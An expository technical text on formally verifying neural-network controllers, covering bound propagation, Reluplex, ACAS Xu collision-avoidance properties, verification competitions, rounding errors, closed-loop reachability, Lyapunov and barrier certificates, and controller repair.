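For the spoilers, X could be all wheel speeds from 0 to 72 knots with both legs unloaded, and Y could be all scores of zero or less. This is an open-loop property because it concerns the controller's output in a single decision. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether such a property holds. It either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X with an unsafe output) or runs out of time.

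### Bounding the output

One example is the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has two units and one input, x, between −1 and 1. Engineers might want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A reader may notice that y is the absolute value of x, so it cannot exceed 1, but a verifier has to derive this from the formula.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of values through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the two ranges bounds y between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

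Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The property therefore holds for every x between −1 and 1.

Better tools carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These formulas keep track of how both units depend on the same input, so the x terms cancel when the two lines are added, leaving 1. The tool can therefore prove that y, the sum of the two units, is at most 1 without splitting the problem into cases.

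In a larger network, each straight line leaves some slack, and the slack grows from layer to layer. Tools therefore combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole input set. If they lie within the safe set, the property holds.
2. If not, run the network on a few inputs that look likely to cause trouble. If one gives an unsafe output, report it as a counterexample.
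3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and return to step 1 for each part. The tool can halve the range of one input, or treat one unit as on in the first part and off in the second.

The property holds once the tool has proved it for every part.

On the spoiler network, this procedure finds the fault. With both legs unloaded, h₁ is 0. Wheel speeds from 0 to 72 knots make h₂ range from 0 to 0.72, so the score lies between −0.5 and 0.22. These bounds do not prove the property, so the tool tries an input at the edge of the range, 72 knots. The score there is 0.22 and the spoilers rise, which is a counterexample. The developers could then retrain the network and run the verifier again.

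Halving input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of five ranges once gives 32 parts, but doing the same for 100 inputs gives about 10³⁰. For networks with many inputs, tools mostly split on units instead.

### Searching with a solver

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford took another approach in 2017 with a tool called Reluplex. They wrote down the network together with the opposite of the property, and searched for values that satisfy everything at once. For the two-unit example, the constraints are

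p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), y = p + q, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1.5

Any solution would be a counterexample to the claim that y stays below 1.5. If there is no solution, the claim is true.

Without the two ReLU constraints, this would be a linear programming problem, which engineers have solved with the simplex algorithm since the 1940s. Reluplex sets the ReLU constraints aside, uses simplex to find a solution to the rest, and then repairs the ReLU constraints that the solution breaks. Simplex might return x = 0, p = 1 and q = 0.5, which gives y = 1.5. But ReLU(0) is 0, so p should be 0. Lowering p to 0 makes y too small, so Reluplex has to change something else.

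If repairs to the same unit keep failing, Reluplex splits on that unit. When x is at least 0, p equals x and q is 0, so y cannot exceed 1. When x is at most 0, y equals −x and again cannot exceed 1. Since y cannot be 1.5 in either case, there is no counterexample. Because Reluplex splits only when repairs fail, it can often settle a question without considering most of the on-and-off patterns.

### Why no method is fast on every network

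Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, as it can here by running the network on a proposed counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other problem in NP.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and the solver has to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A single unit can check that condition:

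ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

The unit outputs 1 if x₃ is true and the other two variables are false, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each condition adds up the outputs, and a few more units rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. The total is 0 only if every condition holds, so a verifier that checks whether the total is always at least 1 is checking whether the puzzle has no solution.

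Nobody has found a fast method for solving 3-SAT in half a century, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, a verifier's running time may therefore grow exponentially with the size of the network, though a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks trained to replace the score tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the system as taking seven quantities as input.

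| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft |
| θ | Direction of the other aircraft, relative to the drone's heading |
| ψ | Heading of the other aircraft, relative to the drone's heading |
| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the drone and of the other aircraft |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advice |

The system scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It issues the one with the lowest score. The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 units, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit in about 2.4 megabytes, while the tables need more than two gigabytes.

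Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, which have since become the field's standard test. Property 3 is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and coming towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

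then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

When θ is near 0, the other aircraft is straight ahead, and when ψ is near π (3.14), it is flying in the opposite direction. Reluplex proved the property for 42 of the networks. The researchers left out three networks because "clear of conflict" can be the right advice in the situations they cover, where the previous advice was also "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have the longest time before they lose vertical separation.

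The proof of Property 3 covers infinitely many situations, but in all of them the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They are less than a second apart, so no turn could help. These situations make up only about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range by volume. Property 3 is therefore a useful check for gross errors, but it does not cover the half-minute before, when good advice would prevent a collision.

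### What current tools can prove

In the original work, checking a single ACAS Xu property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Since 2020, researchers have measured progress in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

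A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. It gains points by guessing only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools finished the 2025 contest. α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 instances solved, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and a larger set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The tool computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and combines them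 with branch and bound, an approach the best tools now share. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

The table shows results for some of the 2026 problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Instances | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
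| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 62 |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Most of the counterexamples do not indicate a danger, because the contest applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including those that the original researchers had left out. Four tools also solved all 100 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks, which had up to 100 variables, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice.

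The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances and only 80 per cent of those for the much smaller CIFAR-100 networks. One likely reason is that some VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, so few units can switch between on and off. A property that covers a wide range of inputs can be harder to prove on a small network than a narrower property on a large one.

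The contest results also make the tools look somewhat better than they are. Several tool developers proposed problems, entrants voted on which problems counted in the main track, and developers may tune their tools to each set. The best tool solved 38 of 60 instances that another researcher chose to span a wide range of difficulty.

Large language models are far bigger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) claim to have brought verification to production scale with a model of 105.8 million parameters that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga freighters. They proved that its decisions were stable for 4 of 10 sampled problems and found counterexamples for the other 6. The evidence is weak, because the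 work began at a hackathon and another of its results is hard to believe. For one training method, the share of handwritten digits for which they report a proof rises from 18 to 78 per cent as the permitted change to the image grows from 0.01 to 0.08. A proof for the larger change also covers the smaller one, so the share should fall or stay the same as the permitted change grows.

Many controllers, such as the ACAS Xu networks, take a handful of measurements and choose among a few actions, and are small enough for current tools to verify. The language-model agents that review grid outages present a more basic problem than size, because nobody knows how to define "a correct summary of this outage request" as a set of safe outputs.

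### When a proof is wrong

Most proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a program that computes (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets the correct answer, 1. Processors add a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. A score that was proven never to exceed zero can therefore exceed it on the aircraft's computer if the true maximum is very close to zero.

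In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exploited this weakness to attack image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust. They used rounding errors to find images that violated the verifier's guarantee.

The 2025 contest ran into the same problem when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of a millionth. The change had little effect on most tools, but 382 more of the properties that one tool, SobolBox, had reported as proven now counted as wrong. SobolBox samples outputs and looks for the extremes instead of computing guaranteed bounds, and its developer acknowledges that its positive results are not proofs. DO-333 requires a sound method, so an aviation regulator would reject SobolBox.

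For 2026, the organisers stopped applying a tolerance to a counterexample's inputs and checked its outputs on one fixed software version. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't show which answer is right. Engineers can avoid most of the problem by proving a stricter property, such as that the spoiler score stays below −0.01 instead of 0, if rounding errors always total less than 0.01. Some verifiers also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always includes the true one.

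The verifier itself may have errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no equally simple check on the answer "proven". In the 2026 contest, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of an image-recognition benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better on that kind of network, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave 10 answers elsewhere in the contest that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. This would also help with certification, since developers would have to qualify only the checker instead of a large and fast-changing verifier.

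### Learned power flow

Grid operators would like a learned model to replace the slow optimisation that finds a low-cost dispatch of generators. In alternating-current (AC) optimal power flow, the solution must satisfy the physics of the network and the limits of the equipment. A learned model predicts the solution directly from the loads, so nothing guarantees that its prediction is physically possible.

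Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory turned this concern into a VNN-COMP problem set called ml4acopf. They attached a second network to the trained model. It takes the predicted dispatch and computes how far it violates each of four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: the power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it.
- Thermal limits: the flow on each line stays within the line's rating.
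- Generation limits: each generator stays within its minimum and maximum output.
- Voltage limits: each voltage stays within its permitted range.

For example, if a substation receives 80 megawatts from its lines and its customers use 79, the prediction leaves 1 megawatt unaccounted for. A learned model almost never balances exactly, so the property allows a small violation. The researchers start from a set of loads for which they know a workable dispatch, let the loads vary a little, and require that

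for every load d near d₀, violation(d) ≤ tolerance

The second network is harder to verify because AC power depends on sines, cosines and products of voltages, which a ReLU solver such as Reluplex cannot handle. α,β-CROWN can bound them, and it proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples to 6. The researchers had deliberately chosen tolerances at which a simple search for bad loads found none, so the counterexamples show that verifiers can find faults that such a search misses.

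The results are not yet ready for use in a control room. The largest model has 402 inputs, two for each of about 200 loads, while planners' model of the eastern North American grid has about 55,000 lines and transformers. The researchers also acknowledge that their load changes do not exactly follow physical laws. More seriously, they set the tolerances to make the test challenging, whereas a utility would have to base them on what its equipment can withstand. A proof with too generous a tolerance would be of no use to the utility.

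### Learned controllers for data networks

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Zangooei, Weil and colleagues built a tool called diffRL and applied it to three telecommunications controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve sets the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video by choosing one of six bit rates between 300 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. CMARS allocates wireless capacity, and Aurora decides how fast a computer can send data without congesting the network.

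Earlier studies checked such controllers around individual situations. For example, if Pensieve has almost no video left in its buffer and the connection has recently been slow, it should not choose video at 4.3 megabits per second. An engineer has to think of each situation and supply the exact numbers without labelled examples.

diffRL instead compares two decisions by the same controller. Let π(x) be the action in state x, and s a small change to the state. The robustness property is that a small change in the measurements never causes a large change in the action:

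|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in the operating range and every s with all components between −ε and ε

The monotonicity property requires that when one input rises and the others stay fixed, the action either stays the same or moves in the expected direction. For instance, if Pensieve measures a faster connection, it should not choose a lower bit rate. Engineers need to specify only the input, the direction and the tolerances, and the tool checks the whole operating range.

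A counterexample is then a pair of states. Suppose Pensieve chose 4.3 megabits for a measured speed of 3.0 megabits per second, and 1.2 megabits for a speed of 3.1, with everything else the same. A tester might accept either decision alone, but together they show that the controller is reacting to noise. Zangooei and colleagues report that diffRL finds non-obvious counterexamples of this kind that matter in operation.

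To search for such pairs, diffRL gives the verifier two linked copies of the network. Because this is a larger problem than checking one copy, diffRL splits it into smaller questions about particular pairs of outputs, such as whether the first copy can choose 4.3 megabits while the second chooses 300 kilobits. With six bit rates, the second choice can be lower than the first in 15 ways. Existing verifiers can handle each of these separately, though the study found limits to what they could settle.

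The proofs apply to a controller that has finished training and always takes the action it rates highest. If an operator retrains the controller, as the developers of the Jiangsu voltage controller do periodically, the old proof no longer applies, so the verifier has to run again. Repeating the verification is practical if it takes seconds, as it does for ACAS Xu, but not if it takes days.

### Who writes the property

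A verifier can only prove the properties it is given, and people can make the same mistakes writing a property as they do writing a requirement. In the diffRL paper, for example, the printed formula for an action that should rise with an input has the two terms of the subtraction in the wrong order. Taken literally, it limits how far the action may rise instead of how far it may fall. This is probably a misprint that does not affect the software, but a verifier given that formula could report success after proving the wrong property.

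A property can also be clear and correctly written but undesirable. Zangooei and colleagues give the example that a computer should not send faster when it measures more lost packets. This rule makes sense on a wired network, where routers mostly drop packets because of congestion. On a radio link, interference also destroys packets, and slowing down then wastes capacity. Learned congestion control is attractive partly because it might distinguish between these two causes of loss, so somebody who knows the network has to decide whether a counterexample reveals a flaw in the controller or a case where the old rule of thumb was wrong.

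The 2026 contest included 50 instances that tested ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them. We can't tell whether these counterexamples matter without knowing which input and direction the property concerned, because the best advice for a drone may well change from left to right and back as another aircraft's angle increases.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on human authors by using a program to generate the properties. It grouped about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs, each labelled with the correct advice, into clusters that shared the same label. They then used Reluplex to try to prove that the network gives that advice everywhere in the cluster's region, including between the labelled points. They proved this for 125 regions. For another 52, they proved only that the network never gives a particular piece of wrong advice.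 They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn when the correct advice was "clear of conflict", and the system's developers confirmed these errors. The method covers far more situations than ten hand-written properties, but it assumes the labels are correct, so it would miss any mistake in them.

For image recognition, engineers rarely have a better property to prove than local robustness, which means that small changes to a given picture do not change the network's answer. A network could have this property and still consistently mistake a taxiway for a runway.

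The greatest risk is that engineers don't think of a property they need to prove. Suppose they prove that the learned spoiler controller never raises the spoilers when both legs are unloaded and the wheels are still. The proof is valid, since the score is always −0.5 in that case, but the network still raises the spoilers at 60 knots, below the required 72. In hand-written code, an engineer might notice a threshold of 50 where the requirement has 72. A network has no such line to read, so engineers have to rely on the list of properties to catch such errors. Some researchers therefore train a readable decision tree to imitate the network and verify the tree instead.

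For ACAS Xu, engineers could use a verifier to show that the network's advice matches the original table's everywhere, or to list the regions where it differs. This would leave far fewer gaps than checking separate properties. But even perfect agreement on each decision would not show that a sequence of decisions keeps two aircraft apart, and researchers have found simulated collisions when running the ACAS Xu networks in a full control loop.

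## Proving that the whole control loop stays safe

Suppose a drone and another aircraft are flying straight at each other. Property 3, which Reluplex proved for 42 of the ACAS Xu networks, rules out "clear of conflict" at close range, so the network has to advise a turn. A network that alternated every second between weak left and weak right turns would always satisfy the property, but the 1.5-degree heading changes would cancel out and the drone would hit the other aircraft.

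For this reason Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties only "sanity checks". Keeping two aircraft apart is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the drone moves after each piece of advice and on what the network advises next.

A state can also be harmless in itself and still lead to an accident. A car heading at 30 metres per second towards a wall ten metres away has not crashed yet, but it cannot brake in time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "losing set" for the states from which no action can prevent a later accident. The controller's mistake is entering that set, which may happen many steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

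### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting states. The tool repeats three steps:

1. Bound the controller's outputs for all the states in the current set, using methods such as bound propagation.
2. Apply the equations of motion to those states and outputs to get the set of possible next states.
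3. If the new set touches an unsafe state, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to store, so tools enclose them in simpler, larger shapes. If the larger set avoids every unsafe state, the real system does too. But the overestimate can grow with each step.

For example, a substation's voltage is up to 1 kilovolt above or below its target, and once a second a controller removes half of the error. If x is the error, the correction is u = −x/2, and the next error is x + u = x/2. A tool that analyzes the controller and the grid separately adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. That range includes cases in which the controller raises a voltage that is already too high, which it never does. After ten seconds, the computed range has grown to about −58 to 58 kilovolts, although the true error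 is less than 0.001 kilovolts.

As with a single network, better tools reduce the excess by carrying formulas that link x and u, and by splitting the starting set.

Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis to prove that two collision-avoidance systems, which they had modelled on early versions of ACAS X, prevent near mid-air collisions as long as the aircraft's accelerations and turn rates stay within set bounds. One of the systems, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. Its nine networks compress a table of 1.22 gigabytes into 103 kilobytes. They give the same advice as the table 94.9 per cent of the time, and the proof holds despite the differences. The horizontal system was easier to test because both aircraft flew at fixed speeds, one at 200 feet per second and the other at 185.

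### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the original ACAS Xu networks are safe at every speed in their training range. They made assumptions that favoured the networks: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and at once. A real system would have to handle much more, so one that fails even under these conditions is not safe.

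An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left. Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then gives one advisory for each grid cell, and running it once shows which.
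2. Divide all the possible collision states into small pieces. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which made 1,267,200 pieces.
3. For each piece, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
4. Keep only the earlier cells in which the network would have given that advisory.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no earlier states remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the search arrives at a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a route to one.

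Such a route leads to a collision in the system with rounding but might not without it, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they could refine the grid and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and drones using the original networks collided too. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. In a more troubling case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the network advised a turn that took the drone back into it.

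The way the system represents angles may have caused a third collision, 159 seconds after the start. The direction of an aircraft directly behind can be either −180 or 180 degrees, so the input jumped from one end of its range to the other as the intruder crossed directly behind. The advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which a proof would succeed. They used a finer grid and proved the system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof failed for 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a real collision at 964. The successful proof applies only to networks with the rounding step in front of them. It also has little practical use, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises.

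They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each type of encounter.

| Type of encounter | Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | Fastest drone in any simulated collision | Fastest drone in a collision found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft at the same altitude | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Vertical separation shrinking | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

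Batches of the second type averaged 0.07 collisions, so a team that ran only one would have had about a 93 per cent chance of seeing none. The networks' original evaluation also used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but drew them from realistic flight patterns. Such evaluations typically compare the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as with the intruder from behind.

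These networks were prototypes based on an early version of the ACAS Xu logic, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions. Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so it is unclear how many collisions come from the compression and how many from the table itself. Rule-based logic can fail this kind of analysis too. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), researchers had already shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe.

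That paper takes a different approach to networks for vertical avoidance. It starts with a rule, called an envelope, that lists the permitted actions in each state, and a mathematical proof that any aircraft obeying the rule stays safe indefinitely. A verifier then only has to show that the network always chooses a permitted action. This reduces the closed-loop question to one about single decisions, so no error builds up over time.

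Rounding is also attractive for certification because it makes a network of any size behave like a large lookup table. At the fixed speeds used for the simpler horizontal system, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, while an earlier forward analysis of that simpler system took 227 processor-hours. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits only controllers with a few inputs.

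### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachability proof over 20 seconds normally covers only those 20 seconds. It extends to all time if the latest set of reachable states lies entirely inside the previous one, because the system can then never leave that previous set. A certificate also proves safety for all time, but without following the system step by step.

The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician who introduced it in 1892. It assigns each state a number V(x), much like an energy. Let the system obey dx/dt = f(x), where f includes the controller, and let x = 0 be the target. The conditions are

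V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If V always falls and is zero only at the target, a system that stays in the region must settle at the target. In the voltage example, V = x² works because x halves each second, which cuts V to a quarter of its value. This calculation avoids the ranges that grew to 58 kilovolts.

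A barrier certificate proves that the system avoids danger, whether or not it settles. It is a function B with a threshold η such that

B(x) ≤ η for every starting state

B(x) > η for every unsafe state

∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in the region

The system cannot reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise above η and the third condition prevents that. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that a failed search for a barrier certificate is inconclusive for a nonlinear system, which may be unsafe or may be safe but need a different function.

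No general recipe produces these functions, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop. A training program proposes V, a verifier looks for states where V breaks a condition, and the program retrains V with those states added. The loop ends when the verifier finds no such states.

Their verifier divides the state space into regions where the same units stay on, so V is linear in each region. The lowest value of V in a region is therefore at a corner, and V is positive throughout the region if it is positive at every corner. The slope of V is also constant within a region, so the verifier only has to bound the physics. The number of regions is often manageable. An ACAS Xu network has up to 10⁹⁰ possible on-and-off patterns, but Hyperlyve took eight seconds to find 39,835 regions in the part of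 the input space it searched.

Hyperlyve trained and verified a Lyapunov function for a pendulum with a small neural controller in 11 seconds. Doing the same for a two-jointed robot arm took 53 minutes. Hyperlyve verified the arm's finished function in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools in the 2026 verification contest, each ran out of time after an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, so the worst case may take exponential time, as it does for single decisions.

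Hyperlyve reportedly certifies larger regions than rival tools, but a system may not converge from every state in them. One that starts near the edge of a region can leave it while the Lyapunov function V is still falling, and the conditions on V may not hold outside it. Convergence is certain only from states where V is lower than its minimum on the region's boundary.

### A stable frequency controller for the grid

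On a power grid, engineers can sometimes build the certificate into the controller. When generation exceeds demand, generators speed up and the frequency rises. A battery can counter this by absorbing power, and can supply power when the frequency falls. For a single generator and a battery, a simplified model is

M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

where ω is the deviation from normal frequency, M is the generator's inertia, D is the natural damping and u(ω) is the power the battery absorbs. Take V = ½Mω², which behaves like the energy of the deviation. Its rate of change is

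dV/dt = −Dω² − ω u(ω)

This is negative for every nonzero ω as long as u never has the opposite sign to ω, meaning that the battery never supplies power when the frequency is high or absorbs it when the frequency is low. Any network that obeys this rule gives a stable system, whatever its weights.

Wenqi Cui and colleagues at the University of Washington used this idea in the early 2020s. They designed networks whose output always rises with ω and is zero when ω is zero, and trained them by reinforcement learning to limit both the frequency deviation and the cost of correcting it. With several generators, V also needs a term for the energy associated with the angles between them. In simulations of a ten-generator model of the New England grid, the learned controllers performed better than the usual controllers, which adjust power in proportion to the deviation.

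This design needs no verifier after training, and the proof still holds if the controller is retrained. The method requires knowing a suitable energy function in advance, which engineers have for frequency control but not for most learned controllers. The evidence comes from simulation, not from an operating grid.

### What closed-loop tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual exercise for closed-loop verification tools, includes a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several versions, so there are 23 problems in total. At least one tool proved that the requirement holds in 14 of these problems, and at least one found a violation in 7 others. The remaining two are still open in their full form. The table shows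 five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor | Climb to a set height and stay there | Proved by two tools; a third could not decide |
| Airplane | Keep sideways drift and attitude within limits for 2 seconds | Violation found by three tools |
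| Cart and pole | Balance the pole within 8 seconds | Proved by one tool, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance for 40 seconds | Unsolved |

The cart-and-pole controller acts 50 times a second, so excess can build up over hundreds of steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, leaving less than 3 per cent of the original set. In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behave well but the computed set "explodes", much as the voltage range did.

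None of the controllers has more than 1,000 units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The contest for single decisions, by comparison, included a network with 138 million parameters. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

Training a controller on whole sets of nearby states can make it easier to verify. In one benchmark where controllers steer a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets.

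A violation in these results is not always the controller's fault. In one version of the VerticalCAS benchmark, an aircraft descends at 28.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically. The pilot can pull up at no more than a third of the acceleration of gravity. Even if the pull-up starts at once, the gap is less than 98 feet after two seconds, so no controller could meet the requirement. The aircraft are still 23 seconds apart horizontally at that point, so they are not yet close to colliding.

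### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, developers can retrain the controller, but retraining changes its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. Blocking the last action before the accident is often too late, because the system is already in the losing set, where no action can guarantee safety. Kresse and colleagues therefore developed ReachECO, which uses the failed proof to identify which earlier decisions to change.

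ReachECO works on controllers that divide their inputs into cells and take one fixed action in each. It runs a reachability analysis until the computed set of reachable states includes an unsafe one, then looks for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds a safe alternative or reaches the start. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver picks one action per cell that works for all of them, preferring actions close to the original ones. ReachECO then repeats the proof.

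On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each, given only the requirement that the cars must not collide. The resulting proofs hold for all time. After another 200,000 steps of retraining with an existing method, all five controllers still had failures in tests. For a docking spacecraft, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

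A third controller, for a small car, had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, but an attempt to prove it safe failed. The proof succeeded after ReachECO changed 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that those cells may have contained a rare fault, or may have looked dangerous only because the computed sets were too large. The repair is quick enough to be worthwhile in either case.

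The method does not yet apply to ordinary neural networks, and the examples have few variables. Its guarantee also depends on formulas that enclose the motion in each benchmark. Kresse and colleagues derived these with the help of generative AI and then checked them. An error in the formulas would invalidate the certificate, even if the repair program worked correctly.

### When the model is wrong

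Every proof in this section assumes that the equations for the plant, the physical system under control, are right. Small differences in modelling assumptions can change the result. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time, using a model in which the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The tool Immrax used a model with continuous updates and found that the same controller violated the requirement.

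Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are often unavailable, and that the models engineers do have tend to be either simplified or too complex to use. They survey methods that derive guarantees from recorded data instead. Some guarantees are statistical, while others assume a limit on how sharply the plant's behaviour can change between the recorded points.

In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) use simulation to certify, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of a violation is at most ε. They write that their policy guarantees that a simulated humanoid robot never falls, but a statistical certificate cannot show this. With ε set at one in a million, the ACAS Xu networks could have been certified for encounters with shrinking vertical separation, even though about one random run in 21 million ended in a collision. The certificate also depends on the simulator.

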